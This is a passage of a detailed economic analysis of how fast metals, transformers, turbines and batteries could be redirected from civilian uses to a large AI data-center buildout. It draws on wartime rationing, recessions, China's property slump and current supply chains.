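The robots' motors need strong magnets made from rare earth metals, which are much scarcer than steel, copper or aluminum. A humanoid can have 30 or more motors, and Castilloux estimates that 10 billion robots would take more than 100 times the world's current magnet production. At that rate, building 100 million robots a year would use all the magnets the world now makes, but only 2 percent of its copper. Japanese manufacturers are developing magnets without rare earths, but until those are available in quantity, giving robot makers more steel,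 copper or aluminum would not increase the number of robots they can build.

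## How fast economies have moved metal between uses

A buildout of 100 gigawatts a year would need 15 to 23 percent of the world's refined copper. The redirection argument assumes that other users could give up that much quickly, but the evidence given for this is little more than a reference to the Second World War. There is also evidence from government orders that moved metal out of civilian factories, a recession that cut American car production by a third in a year, and a four-year decline in China's use of steel in apartment blocks.

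A buyer can get metal by outbidding other users without any administration, but users who badly want the metal can keep paying for it. A government order binds those users too, though someone has to write it, enforce it and decide where the metal goes.

### Outbidding other users

Economists measure the response to prices with an elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought or sold changes when the price rises by 1 percent. A short-run elasticity counts only the changes soon after the price rise, usually within a year. If the short-run elasticity of demand for copper is −0.2, a 10 percent price rise cuts copper use by about 2 percent that year. Demand or supply is inelastic when the quantity changes by a smaller percentage than the price.

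Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding market sensitivity*, estimated elasticities for 74 minerals and found supply and demand inelastic within a year for every one of them. Even with a demand elasticity of −1, the limit of the inelastic range, the copper price would have to rise 11 percent for users to cut their copper use by a tenth and 25 percent for a fifth. At −0.2, it would have to rise about 70 percent for a tenth and triple for a fifth.

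Demand for metal responds so little to price because metal is a small part of the cost of most things that contain it. The 25 kilograms of copper in a conventional car cost about $300 at the price of November 30, 2026. If copper tripled in price, the car would cost about $600 more, which would deter few buyers. AI companies would care even less, because the 44,000 tonnes of copper in a one-gigawatt, gas-powered data center cost about $540 million, while the data center costs tens of billions. A rich buyer could therefore outbid others for copper, but the price would have to rise a lot before many of them stopped buying.

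Higher prices also increase the supply of metal. When demand raises prices by 10 percent, supply rises within the same year by an estimated 3.5 percent or so for copper and about 17 percent for lithium. The lithium estimate conflicts with Shojaeddini and colleagues' result, but it fits how quickly owners in Australia restarted idle mines. If the copper estimate is right, a price increase of about 40 percent would be enough to give new buyers a fifth of today's output. That is hard to believe, since Chile expected to mine less copper in 2026 despite record prices.

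Metal use follows factory output much more closely than it follows prices. The Indiana Business Research Center's *Analyzing the Price of Hot-Rolled Sheet Steel* estimates that a 1 percent rise in American industrial production increases sales of hot-rolled sheet, a basic steel product, by 0.86 percent if steel prices stay the same. Historical estimates suggest that a 1 percent rise in manufacturing output increases copper use by about 1 percent and aluminum use by about 1.5 percent. Closing factories therefore frees metal faster than raising its price does.

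*Trump tariff threat built a US copper mountain* (Smith, 2026) reports that American copper stockpiles grew because traders expected a tariff, and had passed a million tonnes by October 2026. That is more than 3 percent of a year's world output, and the government paid for none of it. Shanghai Metals Market's *The U.S. Copper Tariff Trade Is Fading* reports that stocks on the Shanghai exchange fell from 359,100 tonnes at the end of March 2026 to 47,100 on September 24. The tariff explains only part of that drop, because Chinese factories were also buying ahead of holidays.

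The flow reversed when prices did. According to finanzen.at's *Copper price erases Nvidia rebound as investors steer clear of metals* (2026), traders had booked an estimated 30,000 to 100,000 tonnes of American copper for shipment to China by late November, a voyage of about two weeks. Refined copper can therefore cross an ocean within weeks of a price change. Like the 2025 shipments, however, these moved copper between countries, not between uses.

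Governments may not tolerate the prices needed for AI infrastructure to outbid other users for metal. Renshaw and Scheyder (2026) report in *White House copper tariff plan stalls amid affordability concerns, sources say* that officials delayed a tariff on refined copper because they feared raising manufacturers' costs shortly before the midterm elections. The tariff under discussion was 15 percent, rising later to 30. A buildout that doubled the price of copper would anger many more voters and companies, and some governments would probably respond with export bans or price controls.

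### How the United States took metal from civilians in 1942

A government can redirect metal to a new use through several kinds of order. A priority rating sets which customers a factory must serve first. A limitation order caps or bans production of particular civilian goods. A quota gives each user a fixed tonnage. The United States used all of them between 1941 and 1943.

The United States quickly banned the manufacture of many civilian goods after it entered the Second World War. American plants built about 3.8 million cars in 1941. At roughly 1.5 tonnes each, they weighed about 5.7 million tonnes, equal to 7 or 8 percent of the country's steel output. The government froze sales of new cars on January 1, 1942, less than a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the last civilian cars left the assembly lines around February 10. In April the War Production Board, the agency in charge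 of war industry, stopped nonessential construction, and in May it banned iron and steel in more than 400 civilian products. Such orders are easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether a factory is still making a banned product.

Getting the freed metal to the right war plants was much harder. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996) describes how the priority system broke down. Officials rated each military contract, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But an official who gave a contract a low rating could be blamed if it ran late, so nearly every contract got the top rating, A-1. Prime contractors, who could rate their own subcontracts, did the same. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings. A rating ranks orders without counting tonnes, so it can't determine who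 gets steel once the top-rated orders exceed what the mills can make.

The board's next attempt, the Production Requirements Plan, required manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks so that officials could decide what each could buy. The board had too few staff to process the reports, and Time magazine wrote in 1942 that the plan had strangled in its own red tape. Meanwhile, shortages were delaying production, and in July 1942 the government cut back shipbuilding because yards lacked steel plate, valves, turbines and engines.

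### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker working for the War Production Board, designed the Controlled Materials Plan to replace an earlier system. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. The board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) defined each metal by the forms and shapes on an official list, so the plan rationed what the mills delivered.

Each "claimant agency", such as the army, the navy or an office for civilian supply, told the board how much of each metal it needed. There were seven of these agencies at first and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), fourteen by mid-1943. The board compared the requests with what the mills could produce and gave each agency a quarterly allotment. An agency that received less than it had requested had to shrink its program. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors and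 gave each contractor an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. The contractors passed the numbers down to their suppliers, and the mills filled only orders that carried one. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

This table converts Landon-Lane and Rockoff's figures for the last quarter of 1943 to metric units.

| Thousand tonnes, October to December 1943 | Expected supply | Agencies requested | Board allotted | Agencies passed to contractors |
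|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13,950 | 17,780 | 15,150 | 14,420 |
| Alloy steel | 2,190 | 2,670 | 2,370 | 2,190 |
| Copper | 156 | 204 | 165 | 150 |
| Copper alloys | 825 | 987 | 860 | 827 |
| Aluminum | 355 | 364 | 330 | 311 |

The agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel and 31 percent more copper than the country could supply, partly because they expected cuts. The board gave them 85 percent of the steel and 81 percent of the copper they requested. Some agencies manipulated the system for a while. The office that distributed aluminum shapes to aircraft factories overstated its needs and planned production as though it would receive the full amount, and it took two quarters to correct its figures.

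The agencies did not pass on everything they received, and contractors got only 88 percent of the expected aluminum supply and 96 percent of the copper. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that the worst shortages were already over, because people don't leave valuable ration tickets unused. Copper production had peaked in June 1943, before the plan became compulsory in July, and aluminum production peaked in October. Production of both metals then fell because customers ordered less.

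These figures don't separate military from civilian use, but military spending rose from about 2 percent of American national output in 1940 to about 40 percent in 1943. The military share of metal use in 1943 was probably higher than 40 percent, because much of civilian spending went to food and services, which take little steel or copper.

### What the wartime record says about speed

Landon-Lane and Rockoff use monthly data to argue against the many historians who credit the Controlled Materials Plan with the American wartime production boom. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Output turned sharply upward in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943. In a regression that also accounted for unemployment, the plan had no statistically significant effect on total munitions output or on any category of munitions.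 They think the early delays were mostly due to the time it took to build factories, and that high profits then drew companies into war work.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff's evidence is strong against the claim that quotas caused the boom, but it is less useful for judging whether a government can redirect metal by order. The bans on cars, construction and household goods came in early 1942, just as munitions output took off, so they could have freed much of the metal that the new war plants used. Combat and motor vehicles showed no sudden change, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that this category included trucks, which the army could buy straight from civilian production lines.

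In constant prices, U.S. munitions output rose 3.7-fold in 1942 and another 1.8-fold in 1943. The country stopped making cars about nine weeks after Pearl Harbor, but took nineteen months to get a working metal quota system. If superintelligent managers were five times faster, as *AI 2027* guesses, they would finish the quota system in under four months. The delay was mostly clerical, since Eberstadt's files on the system deal almost entirely with finding staff, which AI systems would not need. A fivefold speedup is much harder to defend for factory construction.

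The wartime economy also had advantages that an AI buildout may lack. It began with many unemployed workers, and munitions output grew fastest while unemployment was high. It also produced more metal. American aluminum output tripled between 1941 and 1943 as the government financed new plants at little risk to their operators. Copper mines produced more than a million tons in both 1942 and 1943, but the CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* says they couldn't sustain this because they were losing skilled workers and lacked machinery and developed ore. Some of the metal for tanks and ships came from this extra output, so the wartime totals overstate what redirection alone achieved.

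Metal soon stopped being the main limit. By 1944, shortages of ship engines and skilled labor were holding back merchant shipyards more than steel was. Redirected metal may also have produced less at first than it would have in its old use. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war industries in the first half of 1943 were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939.

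The United States brought the quota system back for the Korean War, which began in June 1950. Time reported that the government would control the steel, copper and aluminum used in defense production from July 1, 1951, and leave civilian manufacturers to compete for the rest. The government needed about a year to bring the system back, even with a tested design and experienced officials.

### The copper rules of 2025

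American law still allows this kind of control. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders first and allocate materials. To control a material throughout the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and critical to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply.

Donald Trump made that finding for copper on July 30, 2025. His proclamation (Federal Register, 2025) covers high-quality scrap and "copper input materials", such as ore, concentrate and cathode. It orders the Secretary of Commerce to carry out the domestic sales requirements he had recommended. Producers would have to sell 25 percent of American copper inputs within the country from 2027, and sellers of high-quality scrap would also have a 25 percent requirement. The share for inputs would rise to 30 percent in 2028 and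 40 percent in 2029, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Imposes 50% Tariff on Copper, Increases “Reciprocal” Tariff on Brazil*. The law firm Pillsbury called this a novel use of the government's power.

The rules would redirect very little copper. More than 40 percent of American copper scrap already stays in the country, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *U.S. Restricts Critical Mineral Scrap Exports* (2026), so many sellers may already meet a 25 percent minimum. The requirements also cover only where the buyer is, so the copper could go into a data center or hotel plumbing.

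The rules have also been slow. In February 2026 the Commerce Department was still asking for comments on how to collect the necessary data from about 500 companies, at 18 hours per response, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Bureau Seeks Feedback on Defense Supply Prioritization Reporting* (2026). In August, more than a year after the proclamation, there was still no binding rule on copper scrap sales. Shanghai Metals Market thinks a full ban on scrap exports is unlikely soon because American plants couldn't process all the scrap.

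The same department moved much faster on battery scrap. A presidential finding on July 30, 2026 led to an order that took effect on August 27. For a year, sellers of tungsten scrap and of black mass (the powder from shredded lithium-ion batteries) must sell all of it to American buyers unless the department grants an exception, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Skillings, a mining publication, reports that the order covers ordinary commercial sales as well as defense contracts, and includes transfers to a company's own foreign branches. A government can take control of a small market within a month under existing law. Doing the same for copper would probably be harder, because black mass has few sellers while copper is used in most of the economy.

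### What slumps free, and where it goes

Recessions show how far metal use can fall when customers buy less. American plants made about 8.7 million cars and trucks in 2008 and 5.7 million in 2009, a drop of a third. Builders started about 39 percent fewer homes. US steel use fell by roughly 40 percent that year and refined copper use by nearly a fifth. Worldwide, vehicle output fell by about 12 percent and crude steel output by about 8 percent.

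Those figures suggest that an advanced economy can get through a year with far less new metal. But the recession cut metal use by making people poorer, and millions lost their jobs. Anyone who wanted to free up the same metal without the unemployment would also have to move the workers into other jobs.

Most of the metal that Americans stopped buying in 2008 and 2009 did not go to a new use. Steelworks idled their furnaces, and American mills ran at less than half of capacity in early 2009. The copper price fell by about two thirds between mid-2008 and the end of the year. The pattern differed only where a large buyer stepped in. China announced a stimulus program in November 2008, much of it for railways, roads and housing, and its steel use rose by more than a fifth in 2009 while demand elsewhere fell sharply. Most of that steel came from Chinese mills rather than idle American ones, so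 it is better evidence that a government can create demand quickly than that metal can switch between uses.

The pandemic stopped car production even faster. American car plants closed in the second half of March 2020, built almost nothing in April, and began to reopen in mid-May. World vehicle output fell by about 16 percent that year, or some 15 million vehicles. Yet world crude steel output rose slightly, from 1,879 million tonnes in 2019 to 1,883 million in 2020, according to the World Steel Association. Demand from construction, mainly in China, more than made up for the drop in demand from carmakers.

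Steel production took longer to restart than to stop. American mills had shut furnaces during the closures, and when customers returned they couldn't get enough sheet. The price of hot-rolled steel roughly quadrupled between the summer of 2020 and September 2021. Anyone redirecting metal would want to keep the mills running, which means having new orders ready on the day the car plants close. Slumps don't show how well that would work, because no other buyers are waiting for the metal.

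### China after the property boom

The recent case involving the most metal is China, where steel use has fallen every year since its property developers ran into a debt crisis in 2021.

| Finished steel use, million tonnes | China | Change on the year | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 954.4 | | 886.8 |
| 2022 | 926.7 | −2.9% | 850.7 |
| 2023 | 905.1 | −2.3% | 873.4 |
| 2024 | 856.6 | −5.4% | 894.5 |
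| 2025 | 796.0 | −7.1% | 922.2 |

The total fall in steel use, 158 million tonnes, is more than the United States and Japan together use in a year. It took four years, partly because builders still had to finish apartments they had already sold, and partly because factories used more steel as construction used less.

S&P Global's *China's manufacturing steel demand set to rise in 2026 led by exports* (2026) forecasts that Chinese manufacturers will use 344 million tonnes of steel in 2026, 3.3 percent more than in 2025, when their use rose 4.7 percent. Manufacturing would then account for 52 percent of the country's steel use, up from 46 percent in 2023. If factories used about 15 million tonnes more in 2025 while total use fell by 61 million, steel use elsewhere, mostly in construction, fell by about 75 million tonnes in one year, close to 9 percent of all the steel China used in 2024. This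 estimate is rough because it combines S&P Global's figures with the World Steel Association's, which imply a larger national total.

Factories took about a fifth of the steel that construction stopped using that year. Some of the rest went abroad. China's steel exports rose from about 67 million tonnes in 2021 to about 119 million in 2025, according to customs figures, an increase equal to a third of the fall in domestic use over the period. Mills also cut production, and crude output fell by 44 million tonnes in 2025 alone. Even though factories and foreign customers wanted cheap steel, much of the steel that builders no longer needed was never made.

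The Chinese government restricted lending to developers to reduce their debts, not to free steel quickly, and would probably have preferred a gentler decline. A government that banned new apartment blocks, as the United States did with nonessential construction in 1942, could free steel much faster than China's debt crisis did. The Chinese case still shows that the country can shift tens of millions of tonnes a year from construction to manufacturing and exports without a plan for each tonne. Even the 75 million tonnes that left other uses in 2025 is at least twice the 12 to 37 million tonnes that 100 gigawatts of AI infrastructure would need.

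Aluminum moved between uses more completely, because the state cap on smelting kept the total from growing much. China installed about 55 gigawatts of solar panels in 2021 and 277 gigawatts in 2024. At the working figure of 10 tonnes of aluminum per megawatt, panels and their mounts took about 2.2 million tonnes more in 2024 than in 2021, or 5 percent of the country's primary aluminum use. This estimate leaves out panels made for export, and the true amount could be half or double that. Meanwhile, the property slump cut demand for window and door frames, which factories make in a similar way to panel frames. This is probably the closest peacetime parallel to redirection for AI, since the metal went straight from buildings into power supply. The shift took three years, but solar developers could build only as fast as they could get sites and grid connections.

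### Battery plants that changed customers

Battery makers have recently switched some production from car batteries to storage batteries, which a solar-powered buildout would need. American demand for electric cars weakened, and a federal tax credit for buyers ended in September 2025, while data centers and grid operators wanted more storage. In mid-2025 the Korean company LG Energy Solution began making storage batteries at its site in Holland, Michigan, where it had previously made car batteries. The new lines, which could produce about 16 gigawatt-hours a year, started up about a year after the company paused work on a separate storage factory in Arizona.

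In December 2025 Ford announced a bigger change, a plan to spend about $2 billion converting a Kentucky plant from car batteries to storage batteries for data centers and the grid. Ford expected the first output within 18 months and at least 20 gigawatt-hours a year by late 2027. The conversion takes this long because the plant has to change the chemistry and shape of its cells, even though it already has its building, its power supply and many of its machines.

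Twelve to eighteen months is longer than Denain and Rivière estimate for retooling a car plant, but these companies were moving at an ordinary commercial pace and had to sign up customers first. The amount of lithium involved in each case is small. At 150 tonnes per gigawatt-hour, Ford's 20 gigawatt-hours would contain about 3,000 tonnes, or 1 percent of world output. Together, the two plants could make enough batteries each year for a little over two gigawatts of data centers running on solar power and batteries alone, or for about 36 gigawatts that needed only an hour of backup.

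## Whether freed metal comes in the right form

Ford expects to need up to 18 months to turn a car-battery plant into a storage-battery plant. Other factories would face similar work in a buildout. Closing a car plant frees sheet steel, copper wire and aluminum castings, but a data center also needs transformers, switchgear and turbines. Freed metal fits new uses better the earlier it is redirected, because copper cathode or molten steel can become far more products than a coil of can sheet can.

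### Steel

Most of the steel in AI infrastructure is the same steel that builders and carmakers buy. Foundations use reinforcing bar, building frames use beams, and server racks and air ducts use galvanized sheet, as cars and washing machines do. Transformer tanks use plate, which shipyards also buy. The World Steel Association reports that exports of reinforcing bar alone were 21.0 million tonnes in 2025, nearly twice all the steel in 100 gigawatts of gas-powered data centers. Ordinary grades are plentiful. The OECD estimates that the world had 640 million tonnes of excess steelmaking capacity in 2025 and expects 745 million by 2028.

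Electrical steel is harder to get. A transformer passes power from one coil of wire to another through a steel core, and the core's magnetic field reverses 100 or 120 times a second. Each reversal turns some energy into heat, and a core of ordinary sheet steel would waste several times as much as one made of electrical steel. Steelmakers reduce the loss by adding about 3 percent silicon and lining up the metal's crystals so that it magnetizes easily along the length of the sheet. They call the result grain-oriented electrical steel.

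The mill first casts steel with controlled traces of other elements and rolls it to about a quarter of a millimeter thick, which is difficult because silicon makes steel brittle. It then burns off the remaining carbon and heats the coils to around 1,200 degrees Celsius in a cycle that lasts several days, during which the few crystals that already point the right way grow until they have replaced all the others. A mill that makes car sheet can do some of the rolling, but it lacks the furnaces for the long heating cycle and the experience to control the chemistry.

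China dominates electrical steel capacity, according to an expert quoted in Fastmarkets' *China electrical steel poised for green boost, but experts warn against overcapacity*. The steelmaker Shougang, cited in SteelOrbis' *China's demand for grain-oriented silicon steel to reach 3.5-4.0 million mt* (2026), puts Chinese capacity for the grain-oriented type at 3.74 million tonnes in 2025. Mills in Japan, South Korea, Russia, Europe and the United States probably add 1.5 to 2 million tonnes, though that is a rough guess. That would bring world capacity for grain-oriented steel to 5 to 6 million tonnes a year, about 0.3 percent of all finished steel.

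A 100-gigawatt buildout running on gas power would need about 300,000 tonnes of transformer core steel, or 5 or 6 percent of world capacity. Power for a data center typically passes through one transformer at the power plant, another at a substation and a third near the servers. Small transformers need roughly a tonne of core steel per megawatt and large ones half a tonne or less, so the total is around 3 tonnes per megawatt, including spares. Solar power would need about three times as much because each block of panels has its own transformer. These figures are working assumptions and could easily be off by half.

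In 2026 the world had more grain-oriented steel than it could sell. Magnetics Magazine's *Price War in Grain-Oriented Electrical Steel Ripples Through Producers* reports that a thyssenkrupp subsidiary ran its French plant at half capacity from January and closed it from June to September, blaming imports priced below European production costs. Mysteel's *Will China's high-end silicon steel enter 'Red Ocean' competition?* says China used 2.38 million tonnes in 2024 and forecasts that Chinese capacity will reach 4.2 million by 2026. American buyers would find less spare supply, because Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer and has a five-year, $400 million contract to supply the armed forces.

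Production capacity for the best grades takes longer to add. Ansteel's thin, low-loss sheet passed the Chinese state grid company's certification only in 2023, and output rose later, according to SMM's *Demand Surge! Boosting China's 2025 Annual Export Volume of Electrical Steel*. China's imports of grain-oriented steel jumped to 161,600 tonnes in 2023, then fell to 72,800 in 2024 once the new production arrived. Large-scale output therefore came about a year after approval, and Chinese mills had spent much longer developing the process.

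Motors use non-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals point in many directions because the magnetic field in a motor rotates. Carmakers and appliance makers buy a lot of it, so closing their plants would free steel that suits the motors in robots, pumps and chillers. An expert quoted by Fastmarkets expected electric vehicles to need 1.15 to 1.3 million tonnes in 2025. That would be enough for about 250 million robots if each robot's motors contain 5 kilograms, which is a guess.

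### Copper

Copper poses the fewest problems of form. The Copper Development Association's *U.S. Copper Demand Surges in 2024* (2025) reports that wire rod mills took 71 percent of the refined copper used in the United States in 2024, copper and brass mills 23 percent and foundries 3 percent. If the rest of the world split its refined copper the same way, about 20.6 million of the 29 million tonnes refined in 2025 would have become wire rod. That is three to five times the copper in 100 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

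Rod mills would need almost no changes, but the factories that buy their rod would need different equipment. Transformer makers wind their coils from flat copper strip that is wrapped in paper or coated in enamel. High-voltage underground cable needs thick, flawless plastic insulation, which some makers apply in towers more than 100 meters tall. A household wire plant isn't equipped to make either product. US buyers waited longer for wire and cable in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025).

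Brass, the alloy of copper and zinc used in taps, valves and locks, is harder to reuse. It conducts electricity only about a quarter as well as pure copper, and a smelter or refinery has to remove the zinc before the copper can be made into electrical wire. Brass mills also melt a lot of scrap directly, so closing a tap factory would free brass scrap as well as copper cathode, and a copper rod mill can use only the cathode.

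Air conditioners use a great deal of copper tube. It can't carry power, but the chillers that cool data centers need much the same tube. Copper mills can also roll busbars. An actor might therefore leave many of these mills running as they are and change only their customers.

### Aluminum

AlCircle's *Where the aluminium demand is* puts world use of aluminum, including recycled metal, at about 100 million tonnes in 2025. Extrusions, which are shapes such as window frames made by pushing hot metal through a die, account for 34 percent of that. Flat sheet and foil account for 32 percent, castings for 23 percent, and wire and cable for only 8 percent.

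Aluminum suits AI infrastructure better than its small share for wire and cable suggests, because most of the aluminum in a data center goes into cooling equipment, racks and enclosures, which factories make mainly from sheet and extrusions. With a grid connection that uses overhead lines, 100 gigawatts a year would need perhaps 1 to 1.5 million tonnes of conductor, out of 8 million. Solar power would add about 5 million tonnes, mostly for frames and mounts, which China's window-frame makers have already shown they can easily make.

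Alloy content matters most when aluminum is used as a conductor. Power lines use aluminum that is at least 99.5 percent pure, because even small amounts of other elements reduce its conductivity. Can bodies contain about 1 percent manganese and 1 percent magnesium, and conduct roughly two thirds as well. A typical casting alloy for engine parts contains 8 or 9 percent silicon and some copper, and conducts less than half as well. Recyclers can't cheaply remove manganese or silicon and instead dilute them with purer metal, so old cans and engine blocks can't become power lines.

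New metal doesn't have this problem. A smelter produces nearly pure aluminum, and workers add alloying elements afterwards in the casting shop. An actor that controlled the smelter could leave them out and cast rod for cable instead of slabs for can sheet. The number of rod-casting lines would then limit output. If those lines were full, the presses that make window frames could make busbars from a similar alloy that conducts about 90 percent as well as conductor-grade aluminum.

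Castings are the least useful form, since carmakers use them for engine blocks, gearboxes and wheels. Foundries could switch to housings for motors and robot joints, but each new part needs its own steel mold.

### Lithium

Storage batteries need to be cheap and last for many charges, but their weight hardly matters, so manufacturers mostly use lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which contains no nickel or cobalt. Roughly half of the world's electric cars, and most of those in China, also use LFP batteries. A production line for LFP car cells can make storage cells with modest changes, and the car cells themselves would work in a container beside a data center.

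The rest of the car industry uses nickel-based cells, which store more energy per kilogram. Switching production to LFP requires a different cathode powder, and the plants that make the nickel-based powder can't easily switch either, because their furnaces are filled with oxygen or air, while LFP powder has to be heated without oxygen. But an actor in a hurry could use nickel-based cells for storage, as grid operators did before LFP became cheaper. They would wear out after perhaps 1,500 daily charges, or about four years, while LFP cells often last more than ten. The nickel-based cells would be better used in robots, which have to carry their batteries.

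### Transformers and switchgear

Factories still have to make the right steel and wire into transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer* reports that the average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. By mid-2025, American buyers were waiting 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 for the type that raises a power plant's output to grid voltage.

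In May 2026, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) put waits at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The same month, a pv magazine (2026) article about the United States cited PwC analysts who found waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. According to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair, the smaller distribution transformers that serve local networks have become easier to get since 2023, when waits passed 100 weeks.

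Large transformers take a long time to build because manufacturers design each one for its site and test it individually. Workers wind the coils largely by hand, and the windings then dry in an oven for days because moisture ruins the paper insulation. Metal supply isn't limiting production. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had risen fourfold and made up a growing part of the price, which used to follow steel and copper prices.

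Patrick Tarver, a dealer who sells transformers from several makers, disputes that there is any shortage. He told Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that he could deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings, and he blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. He has an interest in saying so, but his figure is in line with Rystad's for ordinary units. The world's unsold electrical steel also suggests that core material isn't the problem.

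Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion since 2023 to new or larger transformer plants in North America. Siemens Energy is building a $150 million plant in North Carolina that should open in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant in Virginia for 2028. Virginia Transformer expects to raise output by 70 percent with a $40 million expansion in Georgia. Prolec GE plans to double its output of medium-size units in North Carolina to 420 a year, possibly starting in 2028, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*.

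Rystad expects the world to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, and each gigavolt-ampere is roughly enough to carry a gigawatt. One gigawatt of gas-powered data center might need 1.25 gigavolt-amperes of transformers at the power plant and 1.5 at the substation, so the new capacity could serve about 70 gigawatts a year if all of it went to AI and could make units of the right size. An actor could also take transformers from other buyers. A buildout of 100 gigawatts a year would need only about a twentieth of the world's core steel, so most transformer makers would not need to work for it. But a unit wound for one pair of voltages often won't fit another site, so an actor would mostly have to redirect factory slots rather than finished units.

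Switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect and protect circuits, is somewhat quicker to get. American buyers waited 44 weeks on average in mid-2025, and prices of medium-voltage units had risen 50 percent since 2021. Even rich companies sometimes buy existing plants rather than build new ones. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group and its 11 factories, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026). That sum would pay for about 20 plants like Hitachi Energy's in Virginia.

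### Gas turbines

Gas turbines are the tightest equipment limit. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that the world can make 60 to 70 gigawatts of turbines a year, against orders of 110 gigawatts in late 2025. A year's production is about half of what 100 gigawatts of gas-powered data centers would need. If all of it went to data centers, it could power 48 to 56 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about three times the current rate of construction.

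Gas turbine makers have sold out years ahead. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts that quarter and signed up 20, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and a wait of about three years. It told S&P Global that supply was limiting the market despite the new capacity.

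Data centers are already displacing other turbine buyers. Christian Bruch, who runs Siemens Energy, said many other customers had put off their decisions with so much capacity going to American data centers. Here price redirected finished equipment rather than metal, without any government order. How much further this could go depends on how many of the remaining buyers can wait.

The hottest parts of a turbine limit how fast makers can expand production. The gas driving the blades is hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy, so each blade has fine cooling channels inside, and foundries often cast the best ones as a single crystal. Few foundries can do this, and jet engine makers need the same skills. Steel or copper from a closed car plant doesn't help turbine makers produce more of these blades, but casting capacity taken from jet engines might.

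The investment in turbine production is small. According to Axios' *Gas demand creates turbine backlog and GOP dilemma* (2025), GE Vernova planned to spend about $300 million to help raise output by 40 percent, to 80 heavy turbines or 20 gigawatts a year. It now plans to reach 30 gigawatts in 2030, though an analyst told Utility Dive that this depends on firmer orders. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-size turbines since 2025 and plans 15 more. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, but its finance chief said the company wasn't immediately seeking twice as many orders.

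An actor with control of industry could also avoid large turbines by using solar panels and batteries, though these need a lot of lithium. Truck engines might also work. The world builds roughly 3 million heavy trucks a year, and if each engine drove a generator at a steady 150 kilowatts, one year's engines could supply about 450 gigawatts. They would burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large gas plant and need frequent overhauls, and factories would have to wind 3 million generators. Using them all would also leave a growing economy short of trucks. But even a tenth of those engines would supply 45 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's turbines could.

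### How quickly plants can change, and whether AI could speed it up

How long a conversion takes depends mostly on how much of the old equipment the new product can use. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 6 to 10 months for a car plant assumes that the building, presses and workers stay. General Motors similarly converted several closed car plants to make naval aircraft in 1942, and its first fighter flew about eight months after the work began. New plants take longer. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941 and reached its planned rate of about one aircraft an hour only in 1944.

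New mills take at least as long. In February 2025, ArcelorMittal announced a $1.2 billion plant in Alabama that will make up to 150,000 tonnes of non-oriented electrical steel a year. It aims to complete the plant in 2027. The company's new lines at Mardyck in France took several years to plan, and after they produced their first coil in March 2026, the company still had to increase output and get the products approved.

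The strongest evidence for the fivefold speedup guessed at in *AI 2027* is that much of today's delay comes from causes other than manufacturing. A buyer who waits 128 weeks for a transformer spends most of that time in a queue. Turbine makers' caution about expanding would also disappear if one actor controlled both the factories and their customers. AI systems could standardize transformer designs so that workers wound the same coil repeatedly, and could draw up plans, order parts and train staff during construction.

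However, better planning can't shorten the days that steel spends in the furnace or windings spend in the drying oven. More furnaces and ovens could raise output, but they have to come from other factories with their own order backlogs. Rystad reports that a lack of workers still limits the expansion of grid equipment, and winding large coils is a manual skill that takes practice. Shulman's idea of giving workers AI instructions through headsets might shorten the training, but there is little evidence for it.

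Suppose a new plant takes two years, half of it physical work and half design, contracts, permits and waiting. If AI eliminated everything but the physical work, the plant would still take a year. A fivefold speedup means finishing in about five months, so the physical work would also have to go two and a half times faster. Round-the-clock shifts and a much larger workforce could plausibly achieve that for a simple assembly plant that makes racks, battery containers or small transformers. That speed is hard to believe for a grain-oriented steel mill or a foundry for turbine blades, where yields improve only through months of trial runs.

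### What can move as metal

The table sorts the four metals by how much new plant they need. The times assume ordinary commercial effort, and an actor that controlled industry might halve some of them.

| Metal | Usable in AI infrastructure as it is | Usable after new or converted plant |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | Bar, beams, plate, sheet, motor steel | Grain-oriented steel beyond today's 5 to 6 million tonnes, 2 to 3 years |
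| Copper | Wire rod, busbar, tube for cooling | High-voltage cable and transformer windings beyond today's output, 1 to 3 years |
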